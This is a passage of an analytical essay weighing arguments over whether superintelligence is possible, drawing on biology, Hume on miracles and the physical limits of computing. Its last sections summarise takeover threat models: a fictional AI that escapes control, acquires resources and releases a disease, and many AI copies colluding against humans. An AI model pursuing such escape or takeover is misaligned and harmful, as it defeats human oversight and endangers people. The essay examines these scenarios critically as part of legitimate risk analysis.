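She could work out, for example, that cells can't keep growing. A cell ten times as wide has 100 times the surface and 1,000 times the volume, so it has only a tenth as much surface for taking in food per unit of volume. A group of small cells can grow large without this problem. She could also see that being large protects prey from predators that swallow it whole. The biologist David Kirk used this idea to explain how the multicellular relatives of *Chlamydomonas* evolved.

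She might even have predicted specialised cells. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* reports that theorists expected a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction to favour specialised cells, but that nobody had tested this. In the experiment, ten lines of *Chlamydomonas* lived with a predatory rotifer. After 500 generations, the strains that grew in groups had a convex trade-off, and all of them had acquired identical mutations. The result supports the theory, but the theorists already knew that animals and plants have specialised cells, while the scientist would have had to come up with the idea without knowing that.

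The details would have been much harder to predict. In the experiment by Herron and colleagues, three of the five populations never formed clusters, and an earlier experiment that selected the same alga for fast sinking had produced clusters in only one of ten populations. One of the two successful populations often formed neat clusters of eight cells, while the other formed shapeless ones of varying size. Some strains in both remained single-celled. The scientist could have given odds on clusters forming, but she couldn't have said which populations would form them, and a clump of six algae would have given her no reason to expect an immune system or a language.

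So step 1 is true of a well-informed observer only if it means that she would have missed most of what bodies came to do, not that she could have foreseen nothing. People may be in a similar position with superintelligence. They can name the sciences in which a machine might surpass them, but they can't say what it would discover.

### A story chosen in hindsight

We tell the story of multicellular life because we know it appeared. Suppose people discuss 1,000 future capabilities that nobody can explain, and ten eventually arrive. A capability of this sort had only one chance in a hundred of arriving. Someone who looks back at only those ten may decide that the lack of an explanation is no reason for doubt, since nobody could explain any of them beforehand.

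Aaronson conceded to Pinker that people's imaginations have sometimes been too unconstrained about the future and at other times not "nearly unconstrained enough". Pinker's nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners are an example of the first mistake, and the story of the cells is an example of the second. We can't infer from either example which mistake people are making about superintelligence.

We could also use the same story to defend any fantasy, because the first three steps stay the same if we replace "superhuman capabilities" in step 4 with "telepathy" or "time travel".

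The many independent origins of multicellular life do support the analogy a little. Humans are multicellular, so they were bound to find at least one such origin in their own past, however unlikely it was. But that doesn't explain why brown algae and slime moulds became multicellular too, so the change must be fairly easy under the right conditions. However, these are all cases of cells forming groups, so we can't infer from them how often other unforeseen capabilities arise.

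The analogy supports only the modest point in step 3, that a critic can't rule out a superhuman capability just because people fail to imagine it. A believer still needs some other reason to expect it.

The biology is more useful against premise 2 of the objection, that an imaginable capability is only more of a familiar one. A body can do things that no single cell can do, because its cells specialise and work together. Yet it is made only of cells, each obeying the same chemistry as a free-living cell, and an observer could describe every step from a single cell to a body as a small change. Something can therefore consist only of more of a familiar thing and still do what that thing cannot.

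### Ants who give the orders

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a similar comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He expects a superintelligent machine to have options that no human could think of, so no human can give an example of one. But people can easily give examples of options that ants could not think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and that the humans do what the ants would want "by the ants' own concepts".

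Seven short memoirs by these humans describe how the arrangement might go. In the first, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, and colonies die of an infection that nobody understands. In the second, they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed more on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies. In the fifth, they know a fungus is killing the ants, but they are allowed to take only actions that ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

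No ant could ask for an antifungal, but if ants had concepts at all, they could ask for their colony to survive. That request specifies an outcome, so it would cover the antifungal without mentioning it. Such requests can go wrong, as the anteater farms show. The humans kill anteaters, which is what the ants rewarded, but by a method the ants would have rejected had they understood it.

The last memoir goes beyond outcome specification. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do, and decides to send some ants on a journey at near light speed. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such a journey would no longer be ants as we know them. People might face the same problem if a machine offered them something they lacked the concepts to judge.

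The comparison helps explain what an option that people can't conceive would be, but it doesn't show that any exist. Conitzer acknowledges that he assumes a machine as far above us as we are above ants, and that the comparison breaks down in other ways, since ants didn't create humans. Real ants also have no more idea of a good future than cells do. People can at least question a machine about its proposals and ask for a simpler explanation.

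Conitzer suspects that many researchers working on controlling superintelligence imagine a milder kind, such as a machine that understands every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still follow its reasoning on any single question, with effort and help. He is not convinced that machines would stop there, because he sees no reason to be confident that people can learn to understand everything important.

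### The super-cell

A recent fable uses the comparison with cells to argue against building a superintelligence. It is set in a biofilm, a community of bacteria, before multicellular life exists. Food is running short, and some of the bacteria discuss a "super-cell", which would be larger and cleverer than any other cell and would never die. Sceptics object that no cell could be better than all the specialists at everything. The believers reply that a horde of super-cells would not need to be in order to eat all the other cells.

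The super-cell stands for both a superintelligence and a cancer cell. The fable's moral is that life achieved its greatest feats through cooperation among ordinary cells, not by enlarging one of them. Trillions of ordinary cells travelled to the Moon together, in bodies that have ways of stopping cells from multiplying without limit. According to the moral, people should therefore learn to cooperate better instead of building a machine that outthinks them.

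One reader objected that normal cells don't defeat cancer, which loses only because it runs out of resources. The fable's author partly agreed but replied that healthy bodies also stop many faulty cells early, and that medicine helps. Another difficulty is that a free-living bacterium already divides whenever it has enough food, so unlimited growth was nothing new in the biofilm. Cancer became a disease only once there were bodies whose cells had to limit their growth.

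The fable doesn't challenge the concept of superintelligence. A human body is so far beyond a bacterium that the happy ending depends on something like a superintelligence. The only dispute is over how such a thing comes about, and biology can't settle that question for machines, since a superintelligent system might itself consist of many cooperating programs. The analogy proves little by itself, because the same history can be used both to support superintelligence and to warn against it.

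### AI as an evolutionary transition

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that AI and multicellular life are events of the same kind. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he applies an idea of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who in 1995 listed eight major transitions in evolution. The origin of animals, plants and fungi is sixth on their list, and the origin of human language is last. Such transitions have three features:

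- Things that used to reproduce independently combine into something larger and can then reproduce only as part of it.
- The parts divide the work among themselves.
- New ways of storing and passing on information appear.

Agüera y Arcas would extend the list to include farming, cities, the Industrial Revolution and now AI, which he sees as a partnership between people and machines. He notes that people in modern cities can't survive alone any more than a cell taken from a body can. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed most of the electronics in the United States, food and water supplies would fail and a great many people would die, but the Pirahã, who hunt and gather in the Amazon, would not notice.

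AI fits the second and third features fairly well. It doesn't fit the first, because people can still have children without computers, as the Pirahã do. Depending on machines for food is also different from being unable to reproduce without them. The comparison is therefore looser than the list suggests. But the argument from cells treats people as onlookers who fail to foresee a new kind of being, and the comparison corrects this by treating them as parts of that being, as Agüera y Arcas does.

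He also argues that humanity has no threshold of superintelligence left to cross, because it is "already collectively superintelligent". Individuals know surprisingly little. In one study, most people could not correctly draw a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain, and regular cyclists often failed too. Damien Sullivan made a similar claim in the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that companies were already superintelligences because they could make things too complicated for any of their members to grasp.

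If they are right, at least one form of superintelligence, the collective form, is possible, because it already exists. Critics of the concept can usually accept this form. But the argument also shows that "human performance" in Bostrom's definition can mean two very different things, the performance of individuals or the performance of organisations. For example, a machine might far surpass every individual at designing aircraft and still do worse than Boeing.

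## The comparison with belief in miracles

A Boeing 747 would have looked like a miracle to anyone alive in 1700, yet it breaks no law of nature and engineers can explain how it flies. According to premise 4 of the objection, superintelligence is different because a claim about a capability nobody can specify deserves no more belief than a report of a miracle. Pinker listed "miracle" among the words that people can define even though they refer to nothing real, and Kelly called superhuman AI a myth.

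The comparison runs together three charges:

- A superintelligence would break the laws of nature.
- Nobody has explained how one would work.
- No observation could ever count against the belief in one.

A person can ask others to believe in a breach of natural law without leaving the mechanism unexplained or making the claim untestable, and can likewise commit either of the other faults alone. Someone selling a perpetual motion machine asks buyers to believe in such a breach, but he can show them every part, and they can test the machine by watching whether it stops.

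### Hume on miracles

Hume, in *On Miracles*, an extract from his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), defined a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". For Hume, a dead man coming back to life would be a miracle because nobody in any age or country has observed it, while the sudden death of a healthy man is not, because people have often seen that happen. In a longer definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he added that a deity or "some invisible agent" must cause the violation.

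In *Hume's Miracles*, a chapter of his book *The Everlasting Check*, Alexander George notes a difficulty with Hume's argument. If a law of nature is a true description of what always happens, nothing can violate one, and Hume has ruled out miracles by definition. But Hume went on to weigh the evidence for miracles, so he may have used "law" to mean only a pattern that has held in everyone's experience so far.

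Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he compares the likelihood that the witness is lying or mistaken with the likelihood that the man really did return, and rejects the less likely explanation.

We can put this in terms of odds:

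odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the odds on a claim are one to a million before anyone testifies, and the testimony is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The testimony makes the odds one to a thousand, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The evidence is strong, but the claim is still almost certainly false. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* defends this way of combining prior odds with the strength of the evidence.

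Low prior odds don't always outweigh ordinary testimony. If a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, readers believe it, though the odds against that number were a million to one. Suppose the paper prints the right number 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are equally likely to produce any of the wrong numbers. It would very rarely print this number by mistake, so the report is about 99 million times more likely if the number won than if it didn't, and readers can be 99 per cent sure. Several witnesses together can also overcome low prior odds. For the one-in-a-million claim, a second witness as good as the first makes the odds even, and a third makes them a thousand to one in favour. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, used this kind of reasoning against Hume in the 1830s. It works only if the witnesses are independent, because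 three people who all heard the story from one traveller add little to the traveller's own testimony.

Philosophers still disagree about how strong Hume meant his argument to be. Rockwood's *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles* describes two readings. On the first, miracles are so rare that any report of one is very probably false, though good enough evidence could outweigh that improbability. On the second, our constant experience of the laws of nature is decisive against any testimony for a miracle. A critic of superintelligence can use the second version only by naming a law of nature that a superintelligence would break. The first applies to any surprising claim, and its result depends on how improbable the claim is and how strong the evidence for it is.

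Odds of a million to one against superintelligence seem hard to justify. The evidence against resurrection is that billions of people have died and stayed dead. Nobody has met a superintelligence either, but until recently people knew intelligence only from animals with biological brains. Hume discussed a similar gap in experience, that of an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost because he had lived only in a hot climate. Hume thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but classed frost as extraordinary rather than miraculous because the prince had no experience of water in the cold. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh, 2005) similarly distinguishes miracles from marvels, which break no law of nature. By this standard, a machine that outthinks people would be a marvel unless some law of nature forbids it.

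Hume's advice about witnesses still applies. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes AI researchers' bold predictions partly to the vagueness of the field's basic assumptions and partly to opportunism. If a company is equally likely to predict superintelligence with or without good grounds, neither its prediction nor a hundred like it should change our estimate of the odds.

### What the laws of nature permit

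Physics does limit computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a binary digit. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a computer using the same power could in principle erase about 7 × 10^21 digits a second.

Nobody knows exactly how much computing a brain does. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetical operations a second would be enough to match one, given the right software. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 7,000 times that many operations on the 20 watts a brain uses. Present computers are far less efficient than that, but they can use more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five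 million brains.

The ultimate physical limits are much higher. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A computer running at that rate would have to convert its whole mass into energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion, so the figure doesn't show what engineers could build. But a critic who says that physics forbids a machine with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would have to cite a different law.

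The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if its parts have to work closely together. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, so they take about 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres. The parts of a machine spread across a small country could therefore exchange messages as quickly as opposite sides of a brain do. If the machine stretched halfway round the Earth, a message from one end to the other would take about a tenth of a second.

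These figures are about hardware, and enormous computing power is useless without a good program. But they do show that superintelligence in general does not require breaking natural law.

It succeeds against some of the feats people might ask of a superintelligence. The halting oracle is an example, if Fox is right about physics. Another is reading a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length, because every possible message of that length is equally compatible with it. No amount of intelligence could recover the message from the encrypted text alone. A superintelligence might still steal the key or bribe someone for it, but people already know those methods.

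### Evidence of room above the human level

In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that we have "no idea how to create such machines". That doesn't by itself make superintelligence miraculous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* begins with a rough definition of a miracle as an event that natural causes alone can't explain, and natural causes may explain something even when nobody yet knows how.

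Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters that illustrates the difference. A lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house when he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Immediately afterwards, the floor where they had been standing collapsed into a burning basement. The lieutenant had not known that the house had a basement, and he at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. A later interview produced a more ordinary explanation. The water was having little effect, the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that hot should have been much noisier. He had learned from years of experience what kitchen fires are like, and he sensed that this one was different.

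The survival of the lieutenant's crew needed an explanation. A believer in a future superintelligence has no such result to explain, so they need other evidence that minds could do much better than ours.

Brains have biological limits that machines need not share, such as a small energy supply and slow signals. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because a transistor does far less than a brain cell and a brain has tens of billions of cells working at once. Still, a designer could combine a great many parts with faster signals.

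Differences between people are another reason to expect that performance above the human level is possible. Beginners and experts have similar brains, but experts perform far better. Sotala, drawing on Klein and other researchers, explains expertise as good mental representations built up through practice and feedback. Experts usually recognise a situation and know what to do, while beginners work through the options slowly and often choose badly. In unfamiliar situations, experts imagine how events might unfold. A machine could therefore surpass people by recognising more patterns or by simulating events better.

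It could also practise more. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself in nine hours while learning chess. At ten games a day, a person would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

There are also good reasons for doubt. Sotala discusses the argument that the world, like the weather a year ahead, is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be worth much beyond a certain point. He accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans aren't necessarily close to them. This is fair, though his reply includes no estimate of how far away the limits are.

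Practice also helps only where there is useful feedback. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experts such as weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts perform badly. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether it rained, but an intelligence analyst may never find out what would have happened if a government had taken different advice.

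We might therefore expect a machine's lead over people to be large in chess or mathematics and much smaller in politics. AlphaZero could replay a chess position any number of times. A machine could study more political history than any analyst, but it would have only one history to study, because events such as wars can't be rerun.

*AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), gives a different answer to sceptics who see no clear path from existing programs to superintelligence. It argues that people can prepare for things that are hard to predict, and that safety research may take so long that it should begin early. This may be sensible advice about an uncertain danger, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely. Newport could accept it without changing his mind about whether anyone knows how to build such a machine.

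### The Intelligent Designer and the Will of God

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thinks the trouble with superintelligence is deeper than our not knowing how to build it. In the Foresight Institute's *The Black Box Fallacy*, he compares it with Intelligent Design, the theory that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. According to Hall, the theory fails because it explains nothing. Evolution explains the odd features of animals, but to explain them by a designer we would have to know how the designer's mind works. Intelligent Design, he argues, only puts the puzzle inside a black box and treats the box as a person.

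Hall thinks people who talk about superintelligence do the same when they place it further along a single line from cockroaches to humans. He compares this line with the medieval Great Chain of Being, which ran from beasts through men and angels to God. Kelly also rejected the idea of such a line.

Hall also argues that no single way of thinking suits every problem. The physicist Richard Feynman and the statistician John Tukey once discovered that they counted in different ways. Feynman heard the numbers in his head, so he could read while counting but couldn't talk. Tukey, who saw the numbers go by on a tape, could talk but not read. Hall expects any mind's habits of thought to help with some insights and hinder others, and he credits human progress to the variety of those habits. Evolution and science, the two best examples we have of systems that improve themselves over a long time, both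 depend on variety.

Hall asks why evolution never produced one enormous mind if it would be better than many smaller ones. Octopuses, birds and primates developed intelligence separately, but none became superintelligent. He suggests that, past some size, two small brains are worth more than one big one. He guesses that the same will be true of machines, and that the number of minds of a given size will be inversely proportional to that size. For tasks beyond any one person, he expects well-organised groups of human-level minds to do as well as any black box.

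Hall's comparison is fair to anyone who uses superintelligence as an explanation. But unlike supporters of Intelligent Design, people who say that a machine could surpass human beings aren't normally trying to explain something that has already happened. Their claim is more like an engineer's claim that a bridge could be twice as long as any existing one. The engineer's claim needs evidence about materials and loads, but it doesn't have to explain existing bridges.

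Hall's guess about sizes also allows for more very large minds than he suggests. If numbers fall in proportion to size, there would be one mind a thousand times as large as a human one for every thousand of human size. The evidence from evolution is hard to apply to machines because bigger brains require animals to eat more and make births more dangerous, and Hall accepts that different hardware may favour different sizes. His groups of human-level minds, which he agrees may run faster than ours, could also meet Bostrom's definitions of collective and speed superintelligence. So Hall mostly disputes what kind of superintelligence to expect.

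In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson quoted a remark by Anders Sandberg, another participant, that calling the future after superhuman intelligence "unknowable" ends inquiry in the same way as calling an event "the Will of God". Hanson wanted Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded anyone for trying to analyse that future. Deutsch makes a similar complaint about appeals to the supernatural.

Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about what superhumans would be like, despite his intuition about unknowability. He added that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the change came gradually. So he didn't use the word as Sandberg feared, but some of his readers did. They mistakenly treated a reason why inquiry would be difficult as a reason to give it up.

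### What would count against the claim

The claim that a superintelligence is possible sets no limit on when or where one could exist, so no number of failed attempts to build one can strictly refute it. Many reasonable claims share this feature. Searching a thousand planets without finding life would not refute the claim that there is life on another planet, and people don't usually compare that claim with belief in miracles.

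Claims about the near future are easier to test, but not all advocates make them. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives no date and says that a breakthrough might come tomorrow or in ten years. It notes that Wilbur Wright was gloomy about the prospects for flight two years before he and his brother flew. That is a good reason to avoid giving a date, but without one, the prediction can't be proved wrong by superintelligence failing to arrive by a particular year.

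The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took more of a risk in 2025 by predicting in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. If nothing like this has happened by the end of 2035, the prediction will have failed.

Even without a predicted date, a belief that superintelligence is possible should weaken if nobody builds one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people can build a superintelligence and, if they can, an 80 per cent chance that they will do so within 50 years. If 50 years pass without one, her confidence that it can be done should fall to about 17 per cent. This assumes that people keep trying. If governments banned the research, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, she would learn very little from the same 50 years.

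A plateau at human level would be better evidence. Chess programs overtook the best players and kept improving. If programs for medicine, engineering and physics instead matched the best specialists and then stayed at that level for decades, while researchers kept adding computing power and trying new designs, the obvious explanation would be that abilities can't go far beyond ours. The test would have to include programs that learn from results, as AlphaZero did, because a program that only imitates specialists might stop at their level for lack of better examples.

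Vinge described another way he could turn out to be wrong. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had never arrived, and half-jokingly had the analyst cite a law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under such a law, progress would become very slow however fast the hardware improved. If a computer a million times as powerful as some basic machine had an effectiveness of six, reaching twelve would take a computer a trillion times as powerful as the basic machine.

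He also said that a long run of failures in large software projects would point towards the analyst's world. Superhuman machines would be more likely if engineers turned to methods that resembled biology and gave up exact control over what their programs did. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, fit the second description fairly well. This is weak support for Vinge, since a program can learn like an animal without surpassing people, but he had said beforehand what would count for and against his view.

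### Powers to suit the argument

The comparison with miracles is justified when people credit a superintelligence with whatever power they need for their argument, as optimists often do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that ageing, pollution, hunger and poverty would all end. In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, looked forward to fixing the climate and discovering all of physics. The same year, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for committing fully to AI data centres because people were never going to meet their climate goals anyway.

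The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha examines such promises in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a chapter of the Springer collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*. She takes up Ernest Davis's complaint that some writers treat great intelligence as "virtual omnipotence". She accepts that a mind with supreme abilities of every kind is logically possible, but argues that nobody knows how to build one and that it might need so much computing that its answers would come too late. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack the abilities the problem requires.

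Her argument about delay is weaker than the rest. It assumes that a supreme mind would work through vast numbers of possibilities, but part of intelligence is knowing which possibilities to ignore, as she observes of more limited minds. She also doubted that fluency with language would carry over to scientific creativity, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that doubt harder to maintain.

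Her point about the nature of the problem is stronger. Climate change persists largely because stopping it would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, arrive in time, be affordable and be morally acceptable to those it affects. There may be no such solution, in which case even a perfect search would not find one.

Physics also limits what a superintelligence could do about the climate, and anyone who says it would simply "solve" the problem overlooks this. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air requires at least about 0.44 gigajoules per tonne, however clever the method, because the gas is so thinly spread. Removing a trillion tonnes, slightly less than the increase people have caused in the atmosphere, would take at least as much energy as the whole world uses in about eight months. This isn't impossible over decades, but someone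 would have to build the plants and pay for the power, and real plants use several times the minimum energy. A superintelligence might design better plants, but they would still need at least the minimum.

Pessimists can make the same move. The AI Futures Project did so in a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. It predicted that self-improving models would make all of its opponents' "well it can't possibly do this" calculations moot. In separate forecasts, the group gives its reasons for expecting a jump in ability, and those deserve an answer on their merits. But as a reply to an objection, the prediction would dismiss correct calculations, such as Shannon's proof about the one-time pad, along with mistaken ones.

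If a superintelligence can do anything, it can stop climate change and wipe out humanity. People have drawn both conclusions without detailing how the machine would do either. To make a useful argument, a writer has to specify which abilities the machine would need, why it would have them, and what resources it would start with.

### Known skills at greater speed and number

Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet this demand. Their book tells the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control, gains money and computers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. These steps take kinds of skill that computer criminals, fraudsters and biologists already have, so readers can ask how good Sable would have to be at each, and where people would have a chance to stop it.

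Yudkowsky and Soares, however, offer the story only as an illustration. They expect a real superintelligence to win in ways that people can't foresee, much as a chess player can expect to lose to a champion without knowing the moves. But no machine has a record of victories like the champion's. Wide superiority in hacking, persuasion and biology would be some evidence that a machine could win, but then the named skills support the conclusion, and no one can assess what unknown powers would add.

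In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) traces the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a chain of claims that goes back to Good and Bostrom: an intelligence explosion produces a superintelligence, whose aims are lethally different from ours. He objected in November 2025 that nobody had yet observed any of these things. That absence is weak evidence against the explosion and the superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares didn't claim that either had happened by then.

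The chain itself is a better target, since every added step lowers the probability of the whole. If each of the three steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent, far below the near-certainty of the book's title. But that chance is equivalent to odds of one to seven, about 140,000 times the odds of one to a million in the miracle example. A critic can therefore reject the book's confidence without treating its conclusion as being as improbable as a resurrection.

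Other arguments about risk do not depend on superior insight. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, assumed only that machines could match people at most kinds of work. He estimated that the computers needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He argued that this many copies could be a threat if they worked together against humans, even if none was cleverer than a person.

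Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a program that breaks into computers as well as a competent professional and works ten times as fast. A professional works about 40 hours a week and the program works 168, so together the copies do as much as 4.2 million professionals.

Investigators can check each of these figures by testing the program against professionals, timing it, and counting the computers available to run it. They can also look for bottlenecks, such as work that has to wait for people to answer messages or for cells to grow in a dish, and consider that defenders can run copies too. Copies of a single program are likely to share its blind spots, so 4.2 million professionals with different training might find weaknesses that the copies all miss, as Hall's point about variety suggests.

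The argument also doesn't show that the copies would want to do harm. De Villiers-Botha thinks a machine able to solve problems that people have failed to solve would need the freedom to set its own goals, and that some of those goals might be bad for us. Her worry applies to the limited kind of machine she considers more likely, and it doesn't depend on omnipotence.
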